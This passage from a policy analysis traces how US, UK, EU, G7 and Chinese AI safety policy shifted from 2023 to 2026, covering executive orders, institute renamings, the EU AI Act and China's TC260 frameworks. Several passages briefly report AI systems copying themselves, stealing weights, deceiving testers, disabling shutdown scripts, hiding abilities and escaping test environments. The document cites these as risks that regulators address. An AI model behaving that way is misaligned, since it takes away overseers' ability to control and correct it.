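Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on his first day in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, listing the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Trump's opening statement of reasons covers diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but it does not mention AI or explain why he ended developers' duty to report large training runs and safety tests.

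Trump did keep the legal basis for Biden's proposed rules for cloud providers, a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. In March 2025 he told the Speaker of the House that the emergency remained in effect, so a future president could propose similar rules without declaring a new emergency.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a replacement. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed that policy. If a change took time, agencies were to grant every available exemption until it was complete. Officials could therefore keep a safety measure only if it did not obstruct American dominance, however much it reduced risk. Trump also gave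 his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan.

The timing makes this one of the clearest cases of a leader's effect on AI policy. The civil service, the companies and their models were the same on 21 January as on 19 January, and Trump had no new accident or discovery to respond to. Voters had chosen him, but the AI order's position on the list suggests that it was revoked along with the rest of Biden's programme, without anyone first having to win an argument about AI risk.

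### Safety research in the service of dominance

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet the tasks he gave CAISI rested largely on national security. It was to sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign models, and look for backdoors in systems built by adversaries. It was also to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation by foreign governments.

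Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can show in an experiment that a model finds software flaws or deceives its operators, but nobody can demonstrate a permanent loss of control in advance. Lutnick's wording did not forbid CAISI to study loss of control, but it gave staff little reason to put it first. Biden's order, by contrast, had explicitly named evasion of human control.

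The plan that Trump had ordered came out the following month. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), his advisers described a race for "global dominance" and compared it with the space race. Most of their recommendations concern deregulation, data centres, electricity, exports and the use of AI in government. They also kept several kinds of work that someone worried about existential risk would want:

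- **Interpretability and control.** Interpretability research tries to work out why a model produces a particular output. The advisers acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and recommended a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder. Their reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.
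- **Tests of frontier models.** CAISI and other agencies were to evaluate models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because the United States leads in AI, the advisers argued, dangers in American models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.
- **Screening of synthetic DNA.** Institutions with federal research money would have to use suppliers that check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. The advisers wanted enforcement here, and rejected reliance on voluntary assurances.

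The DNA proposal would impose a binding duty on biology laboratories and their suppliers. The advisers proposed no equivalent for AI developers, who would take part in model testing as partners. The advisers did not specify an amount of funding for any of the three proposals.

*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), written on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, welcomed the plan's section on testing but warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described the institute's renaming as a turn from reducing long-term risk towards speed and global competition, while *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie) described it as the institute's "core mission under a new name". Both descriptions fit, because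 CAISI kept the tests for weapons and hacking, which any president would want, but its stated purpose no longer included long-term risk.

The advisers also told the federal standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk, but did not ask it to remove anything about weapons or losing control of an AI system.

### Trump tries to stop the states

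The United States had no federal law on frontier models, so the strictest American rules were likely to come from the states. In 2025 Trump's allies tried to block these rules through preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law. A provision in his tax bill would have paused enforcement of state AI laws for ten years.

Microsoft and Meta made the provision a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and two of Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported it. But Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, agreed to cut the pause to five years and exempt some laws. That deal collapsed during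 an all-night session, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* recounts, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The vote shows how far a president can advance a priority without the legislature's support. It is much weaker evidence about concern over existential risk, because Blackburn's objections had nothing to do with extinction or loss of control. Her objections still protected any state that wanted to legislate on either.

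Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language by November. On 11 December Trump acted alone again. A president cannot repeal a state law, so *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) directed federal agencies to act instead. The attorney general was to set up a task force whose only job was to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" laws within 90 days, and states with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national standard for what developers must disclose, which would override conflicting state rules.

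Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would make preemption permanent. He told them to exempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but he did not name laws on catastrophic risk as an exception. The dispute affected rules on frontier models, though it was mostly about bias. The only state law he singled out was a Colorado act against algorithmic discrimination, and his main complaint was that it might force models to give false answers.

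The Commerce Department missed its deadline of 11 March 2026 and still had not published the list when the Justice Department intervened against Colorado on 24 April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department was joining a suit brought by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colorado's legislature replaced its AI act with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled. The campaign may have influenced that decision, although Governor Jared Polis had already come to support a federal moratorium.

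A year after the December order, Congress had still not passed a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. A state worried about frontier models would probably impose these obligations first. An earlier draft would have preempted state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November 2026 Trahan called for a version that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Democrats were due to take control of the House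 in January, which made her version more likely to matter.

### Starmer's promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* points out that this was narrower than the European Union's AI Act, which covers many everyday uses of AI. The promise was also aimed at the gap Sunak had left. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said before the election that Labour would require companies by law to share their test data.

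The UK's new Labour government first softened its position on AI legislation within two weeks of taking office. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out its legislative plans, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Euronews (2024) reported that many observers had expected a bill, but the government gave no details of one. UKTN's *King's Speech UK AI legislation plans explained* (2024) noted that the wording did not explicitly commit the government to introducing one.

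The bill ministers had in mind would have required companies to give their models to the British institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. The institute would then no longer have depended on the companies' goodwill. The bill was partly meant to address fears that AI could endanger humanity.

In early 2025 ministers put the bill off until the summer. Anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* that the government wanted to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump*. The bill was later delayed again, until after May 2026. Board Stewardship's *UK Delays AI Rules In Favour Of Comprehensive Legislation* reports that Kyle now wanted it to cover copyright as well, after a backlash from artists, while colleagues worried about deterring technology investment. Adding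 copyright tied a short measure on testing a few companies' models to a bitter dispute over who owns the material used to train AI systems.

Nobody outside the government can say how much each reason mattered. The claim that the government wanted to please Trump comes from unnamed sources, and there was a real dispute over copyright. But Starmer had a very large majority in the House of Commons, so Parliament was not the obstacle. Chatham House, a British research institute, concludes that his government pledged to regulate AI but then focused on attracting American investment and aligning British business conditions with American ones.

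Starmer's other initiative moved faster. In January 2025 his government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which dealt mainly with data centres, public computing power and wider use of AI in business and public services. Its author was Matt Clifford, the adviser who had warned about AI's dangers in 2023. Clifford helped Sunak prepare a safety summit and then wrote a growth plan for Starmer because those were the jobs the two prime ministers wanted done, which is a reason not to give advisers too much credit for what leaders do.

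### The British institute becomes a security body

Days after the Paris summit in February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and a new team would study AI-assisted crime with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", reversing a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation.

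The government announced no cut to the institute's budget or staff when it changed the name. Under both names, the institute was small beside the companies it tested. Chatham House points out that a major private laboratory spends more in a week than the institute's founding £100 million, which was meant to last two years.

The institute continued its research on loss of control after the renaming. In April 2025, two months later, it published RepliBench, which tests AI models on the steps needed to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power and stealing a model's weights. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The sum is modest, but ministers could easily have dropped the project, which suggests they did not regard loss of control as a fantasy.

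In 2025 ministers explicitly removed bias from the institute's remit but kept its work on loss of control, much as critics had feared in 2023. They probably did so because bias had become politically awkward in Washington, while rogue software and stolen model weights fit easily under "security", rather than because they had suddenly become concerned about long-term risk.

### From Bletchley to Paris

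Sunak had built the Bletchley summit around the dangers of frontier models. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gave his AI Action Summit in February 2025 a much wider agenda, with investment at the centre. It ended with pledges worth more than €100 billion, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), an essay that follows the same shift across several international bodies.

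Macron had supported French technology companies since his election in 2017. In 2023 France gained an AI developer worth protecting, Mistral, which raised €105 million that June. By the end of the year his government was opposing binding European rules for general-purpose models, although France itself had proposed such rules 18 months earlier. The reversal served the same priority Macron had held since 2017. He also began planning the summit well before Trump's election, so Trump cannot be the reason for its theme.

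JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, as Whittlestone recalls. He dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and attacked European laws on data protection and online platforms, under which American companies had paid or risked large fines. He also argued for less regulation, saying that heavy regulation would unfairly benefit companies that were already dominant. Amba Kak, from the other end of the political spectrum, had made much the same complaint at Bletchley, but she wanted better regulation.

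The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing statement, which dealt with ethics, inclusion and sustainability. Vance's speech made the American reasons clear. British officials said the text was too vague about global governance and had too little on national security, so by their account it was too weak on serious risks. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* records a less flattering reading, in which the refusal was one of several moves to stay close to Trump and avoid tariffs. Both explanations could be true. The statement was not binding, so Starmer could please Washington by refusing to sign it, with almost no effect on British policy.

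### The G7 in 2023 and 2025

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, changed their language just as sharply. In 2023, when Japan chaired the group, they set up the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code covered tests for biological threats, cybersecurity risks and models that might replicate themselves.

Canada hosted the G7 leaders in Alberta in June 2025. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in their *Statement on AI for Prosperity*. The leaders worried about strain on power grids and about people and firms missing out on AI. They promised to help small businesses adopt it and did not mention biological threats or deepfake fraud.

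The host's priorities explain much of this. Mark Carney, Canada's new prime minister, had listed economic growth through AI among his aims for the summit. He was also hosting Donald Trump, who had imposed tariffs on Canada and talked about annexing it. Kraus suggests that leaders trying to calm relations with Trump would hesitate to press him on AI, and Carney had more reason to hesitate than most.

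Canada also hosted the G7 in 2018, during Trump's first term. The leaders' AI statement that year was optimistic about growth but asked industry to address safety, security, bias and misuse, so Trump's presence alone did not keep safety out of a G7 text. By 2025, AI was worth far more money, competition with China had intensified, and Trump was more willing to punish foreign rules that affected American technology companies.

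The two documents are only partly comparable, because the Hiroshima code came from months of specialist negotiation, while the Alberta statement was a short text by leaders on a chosen theme. The statement left the older code in place.

### Did liberal democracies retreat from AI safety?

Kraus argues that Washington and London put competition and growth first, and his evidence extends beyond summits. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, AI companies pledged to limit the risks AI posed to elections, but the pledge expired that December and nobody replaced it. NATO planned to bring in new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some procedural risk to move faster. Kraus attributes the shift mainly to Trump, but also to lobbying, military uses of AI and the growing profits from it. Fear of China added to the pressure, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek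 released a strong model in January 2025 and Nvidia's shares suffered record losses.

The reply is that technical work continued while politicians turned to other subjects. Kraus provides much of the evidence. The British and Canadian institutes signed a cooperation agreement, several institutes tested models together, and Britain continued to back the international scientific report that began at Bletchley. Kraus regards these as exceptions to the trend.

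Much of the disagreement arises because "safety" covers two sets of concerns. The first includes bias and misinformation, and many Republicans had come to see it as disguised left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. The second includes weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials in both countries openly dropped parts of the first set but kept most of the second, although loss of control remained a higher priority in London than in Washington.

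Kraus is right about official statements and about Washington giving up a binding duty, but governments did keep the capacity to find dangerous behaviour, as the institutes' defenders say. Testers who find such behaviour still have to persuade someone to act, and the politicians in charge of the institutes had spent the year promising companies fewer obstacles.

### What it took to undo each commitment

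| Commitment | What it took to undo or change it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | Trump's signature on his first day | The cyber emergency and the testing institute |
| Bletchley's safety theme | A different host with a different agenda | The international scientific report |
| Labour's promised bill | Repeated postponement | Voluntary testing |
| The two institutes | Ministerial announcements changed their names and remits | Model testing and technical research |
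| State AI laws | Congress would have had to act, and the Senate refused by 99 to 1 | Most of the laws, though Colorado weakened its own |

A promised bill was the easiest policy to abandon, because Starmer's ministers only had to keep delaying it. Members of Parliament never got to vote on whether developers should submit their models for testing. Trump had to sign an order, which gave opponents a date and a text to criticise.

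The institutes' survival is surprising, because they had little more legal protection than Biden's order. No dedicated statute established either one, so a minister could probably have closed either. Whittlestone points out that the work of such institutes also suits leaders focused on growth or security, which is probably why these two lasted. They are protected only while their research stays useful to whoever is in charge, and that is harder to guarantee for research on loss of control than for research on cyberattacks.

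## The European Union weighs a law on systemic risk against competitiveness, 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States set up testing institutes that a minister could probably close. The European Union (EU) went further and imposed duties on frontier developers by law, through the AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states. EU leaders then spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to lighten European rules, so the Act is a good test of whether a law survives a change in priorities.

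### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft treated AI as a matter of product safety, so a developer's duties depended on what a system was for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applicants. It barely dealt with models that have no single purpose, such as one that can write code, answer medical questions and prepare contracts. National governments added some rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, but left the details for later.

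ChatGPT came out six days before ministers settled that position. The European Parliament was still working on its own, and added duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other products run. It passed its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. In September, six weeks before Sunak's speech at the Royal Society, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen read Parliament the one-sentence warning about extinction that AI executives had signed in May.

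Kingdon's theory fits this episode well. The EU was already considering a bill, drafted for other reasons, when ChatGPT drew attention to a new problem. Britain and the United States had no such bill, which may explain the different outcomes better than how worried each government's leaders were.

### Why France, Germany and Italy resisted

In November 2023, during the final negotiations, French, German and Italian officials told other governments that they opposed binding rules for foundation models. Their joint paper instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a factsheet about each model and would not face fines at first. The three governments argued that the danger lay in how people used AI, so the law should regulate uses. Critics replied that a small firm building on someone else's model can't fix a flaw in it but would bear the legal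 risk.

France had Mistral to protect, and Cédric O, a former digital minister, was advising the company. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a developer in Heidelberg that had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers including Bosch and SAP. Italy had no developer of that size, so protecting a national company can't explain its position. But all three governments wanted their manufacturers to adopt AI quickly. At a meeting in Rome on 30 October to plan industrial cooperation on AI, their economy ministers had called for less red tape.

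The three countries hold nearly half of the EU's population, but blocking a law in the Council, where governments vote, takes at least four states. Parliament also insisted on binding rules. The deal negotiators reached on 8 December kept binding duties for the most capable models, exempted most open-source models from the lighter paperwork, and let developers use a code of practice to show that they complied. Macron complained within days that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce, but every member government, including his, voted for the Act in February 2024.

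### What "systemic risk" means in the Act

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. The term is much broader than existential risk, since it would cover large-scale election disinformation as well as human extinction.

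The Act mentions the market because the EU based it mainly on its power to regulate the single market, much as Biden based his order on a defence statute. The Act's preamble refers to loss of control in the same words as the Bletchley Declaration, and also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of Biden's, and most estimates put GPT-4 above the Act's threshold. A computing cluster just large enough for Biden's reporting rule, at 10²⁰ operations per second, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours at theoretical full speed. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

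Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and adopt a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. A developer whose model carries systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules;
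- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, a power that US officials did not have under Biden's reporting rule.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The phrase "assess and reduce systemic risks" was vague, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter lists deception, self-replication, self-improvement and a model's resistance to changes in its goals as possible sources of loss of control.

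Before releasing a model, a signatory works out how each risk could cause harm, tests the model for that risk and compares the results with risk levels it set in advance. It adds safeguards and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report explaining that judgement. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, the company has five days to report it.

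An early draft also put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list. The final code lists it only among the further risks that companies should consider. Britain went further when it dropped bias from its institute's remit.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose governments had pushed for voluntary codes in 2023. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The code's weakest part is its test of whether a risk is acceptable, because each company sets its own threshold and then judges whether it has exceeded it.

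### Competitiveness becomes the first priority

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that von der Leyen had commissioned. He called for €750–800 billion of extra investment a year and complained that the EU had about 100 laws on technology. He cited the AI Act's computing threshold as an example of excessive caution. A year later he asked for a pause on only the act's high-risk rules, and he said the code had clarified developers' responsibilities.

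The first measure to be dropped was a 2022 proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, the same day that Vance attacked European regulation in Paris. Governments had been stuck on the text for more than two years, and the commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, denied that American pressure was the reason for the withdrawal, although the timing suggests it was.

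The Commission then proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, on 19 November 2025. Its central change to the AI Act was to delay the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, also pressed for competitiveness. In his invitation to the *Informal EU leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026*, he asked them to give it the same political push they had given defence the year before.

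Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after months of reported deadlock, according to the compliance website Tech Jack Solutions. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
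| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two new prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

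The Omnibus therefore did not delay the rules on frontier models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, and National Law Review warned companies not to treat the amendments as a broad pause.

### From "pace the frontier" to Dublin

In her *State of the Union 2026 Address* on 16 September, von der Leyen called restarting Europe's economy "our number one priority" and praised twelve omnibus proposals for saving €17 billion a year in paperwork. She also returned to the dangers of frontier AI, warning about hacking and self-improving models and citing chief executives who wanted to slow down. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." She planned to invite the main laboratories to discuss how to "pace the frontier",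 a phrase that one critic complained she had copied from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

She could combine the two messages because she had changed her industrial aim. In 2025 she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Now she argued that Europe could gain the most from frontier technology without developing it. If Europe's profits come from using AI in factories and hospitals, it loses little from slowing down a few American laboratories. She also presented safety as a condition of growth, saying that without addressing the risks, "we will never be able to unlock AI’s possibilities" (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026).

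Six days later, more than 20 leaders and ministers issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations. They wanted mandatory testing before release and asked states to explore an international institution that could verify compliance. NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026) lists von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, among the first signatories. Germany had by then moved far from its 2023 position. No French or Italian leader was on the list, though it was still open.

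EU leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, described the agenda as "competitiveness first". Dependence on American technology had become harder to ignore in June, when the US government made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to its two strongest models. In response, the European AI Forum, an industry body, had demanded a summit on AI sovereignty.

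Most of the concrete announcements were about money and computing power. Von der Leyen said the EU was planning seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them. She put the cost of wider technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the gigafactories had stalled because governments were fighting over competitiveness spending in the EU's next seven-year budget.

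The leaders had invited Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI. Hinton's part of the programme covered safety, cybersecurity and jobs, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). He warned that humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI, according to Burne's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (2026). In Xinhua's account, none of the leaders repeated this warning. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation and promised to return to the subject in February 2027, but no decision on catastrophic risk was announced.

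On 30 November Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, gave von der Leyen a blueprint for getting AI into key industries by 2030. The blueprint is a non-binding roadmap (The News International, *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race*, 2026). Its targets include 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030 (Cuomo, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*, 2026). Snabe said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

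### The EU on the four steps

| Step | Score by December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | Strong but intermittent | Von der Leyen quoted the extinction warning in 2023 and warned of self-improving models in 2026. |
| Dedicated institutions | Moderate | The AI Office has a mandate covering loss of control, alongside many other jobs. |
| Money | Weak | A tender for outside help with testing systemic risks offered about €9 million. |
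| Binding duties | Strong on paper | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risk or face fines. |

The EU's scores are almost the reverse of Britain's. British ministers funded a well-regarded institute but imposed no duties. The €9 million tender is only part of the AI Office's spending, but it is less than a three-thousandth of what von der Leyen hoped to raise for gigafactories.

### Did the statute protect the rules?

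Trump needed only his own signature to revoke Biden's order. Moving the AI Act's deadlines took 250 days and the agreement of the Commission, Parliament and Council, and the change took effect six days before the main deadline it postponed. If the talks had failed, the high-risk duties would have applied on 2 August 2026. Deadlock therefore protects a law that already exists, but it kept the liability proposal, which the Commission could withdraw, and Starmer's promised bill from becoming law.

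That supports the claim that statutes outlast changes of priority better than executive orders do, but it can't explain why the high-risk rules were relaxed and the systemic-risk rules were not, since both were in the same statute. The high-risk rules would have burdened thousands of European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, while the systemic-risk rules fell on a handful of mostly American companies. A leader who wants European industry to grow therefore has much more reason to relax the high-risk rules. Timing probably mattered too, since the systemic-risk rules already applied and had a finished code, while the high-risk standards were late. Having to amend a statute slowed leaders down, but their priorities seem to have decided which rules they tried to change.

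A government can also leave a law in place and barely enforce it. The Commission is responsible for policing frontier developers, but it has also promised to cut red tape and wants talks with the same developers. It can raise the computing threshold through secondary legislation unless Parliament or the Council objects. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen praised guardrails while working with the industry to deregulate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the strongest systems and "a credible answer to what Europe will do" if nobody can show that a system remains under human control.

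The Act also has a gap that stricter enforcement would not close. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. They largely do not cover a laboratory in California that uses a model only internally to help build the next one, although recursive self-improvement would probably begin that way. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of covered models in August 2026, and by December it was too early to tell whether it intended to use that power.

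## China places loss of control within development and security, 2017 to 2026

China's binding rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023, a year before the EU's AI Act became law. They mainly control what chatbots tell the public. Since 2024, Chinese officials have published increasingly detailed warnings that AI could escape human control, but the documents containing them do not bind companies. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party throughout this period, so a change of leader cannot explain why the warnings appeared.

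### One word for safety and security

Party documents on AI pair two aims, development and security. Development means growth, higher productivity and less dependence on foreign technology. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so an *anquan* problem can be a chatbot that criticises the Party, a stolen database or a model that evades its operators. In 2014 Xi set out a "holistic" concept of national security. Its foundation is political security, which means above all the Party's hold on power.

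Chinese officials still define AI risks broadly. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Chen also warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The same month, the standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which lists foreign export controls on chips and software as an AI safety risk in the same chapter as models that deceive their testers.

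This breadth makes it easy to add loss of control to the official list of dangers, because anything that threatens the state already belongs there. But loss of control must also compete with older concerns that matter more to the Party. In one sentence, the committee gives development and security equal weight and then calls innovation and development the "first priority", which makes the order of priorities fairly plain.

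### Official texts from 2017 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It raised concerns about jobs, privacy and social stability, and promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. It did not discuss catastrophe, and it came closest to loss of control when it called for international research on "robot alienation", a vague phrase that could include machines turning against people.

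The generative AI rules of 2023 again pair development with security, and do not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. But that October Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a call for developers to keep AI under human control at all times. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks later.

In July 2024 the Third Plenum of the Party's Central Committee set the direction of economic reform. Its decision mentions AI in passages on strategic industries, internet management and public safety. The public safety passage calls for a system of AI safety supervision, alongside measures on food, medicines and biological hazards. The Central Committee did not specify which dangers the system should cover.

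In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's roughly two dozen most senior officials, held its first session on AI since 2018, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Beijing-based Concordia AI. Xi spoke of unprecedented opportunities and risks, and asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of the official summary concerned self-reliance in chips and software, and it contained no scenario in which people lose control of AI.

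Premier Li Qiang took a similar position that July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he argued that humanity should always control AI and offered help to poorer countries. In the Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the conference, China asked governments to test AI systems and share information about threats. The plan included "safe and controllable" among its principles but did not describe a loss of control.

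A year later, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted that Xi had attended the conference for the first time. He said there that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He had endorsed nearly the same wording in a diplomatic document in 2023, so this was not a change of policy, but he was now saying it in his own speech at the country's main AI event.

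### How the warnings became more specific

TC260 describes loss of control in more detail in its safety governance frameworks, which it writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of the internet and AI. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, says it cannot be ruled out that future AI will obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and that it might then compete with humans for control.

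In the second version, published a year later, the drafters described a sudden leap in intelligence before the AI acquired resources and sought power, and they added a principle of "preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle concerned threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the second version also contained much more on weapons. The drafters wanted developers to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. To prevent loss of control, they proposed circuit breakers and a "one-click" control for extreme situations. Nobody knows whether such a switch would work on a system that could anticipate its use.

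In the third version, from September 2026, TC260 stopped treating the problem as entirely a future one. It wrote that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction could exceed their control. A boxed passage cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems. The committee also proposed work on internationally agreed guidelines for catastrophic AI risk.

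This framework's principle on preventing loss of control repeats Xi's words from April 2025 about monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Specialists used his general instruction to support a particular worry. As in Nathan and Hyams's congressional case, it mattered little whether the politician shared that worry.

### What companies must do

| Subject | Main instrument | Force |
|---|---|---|
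| Political and other illegal content | Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Labelling rules and standards, 2025 | Binding |
| AI companions | Regulation, 2026 | Binding |
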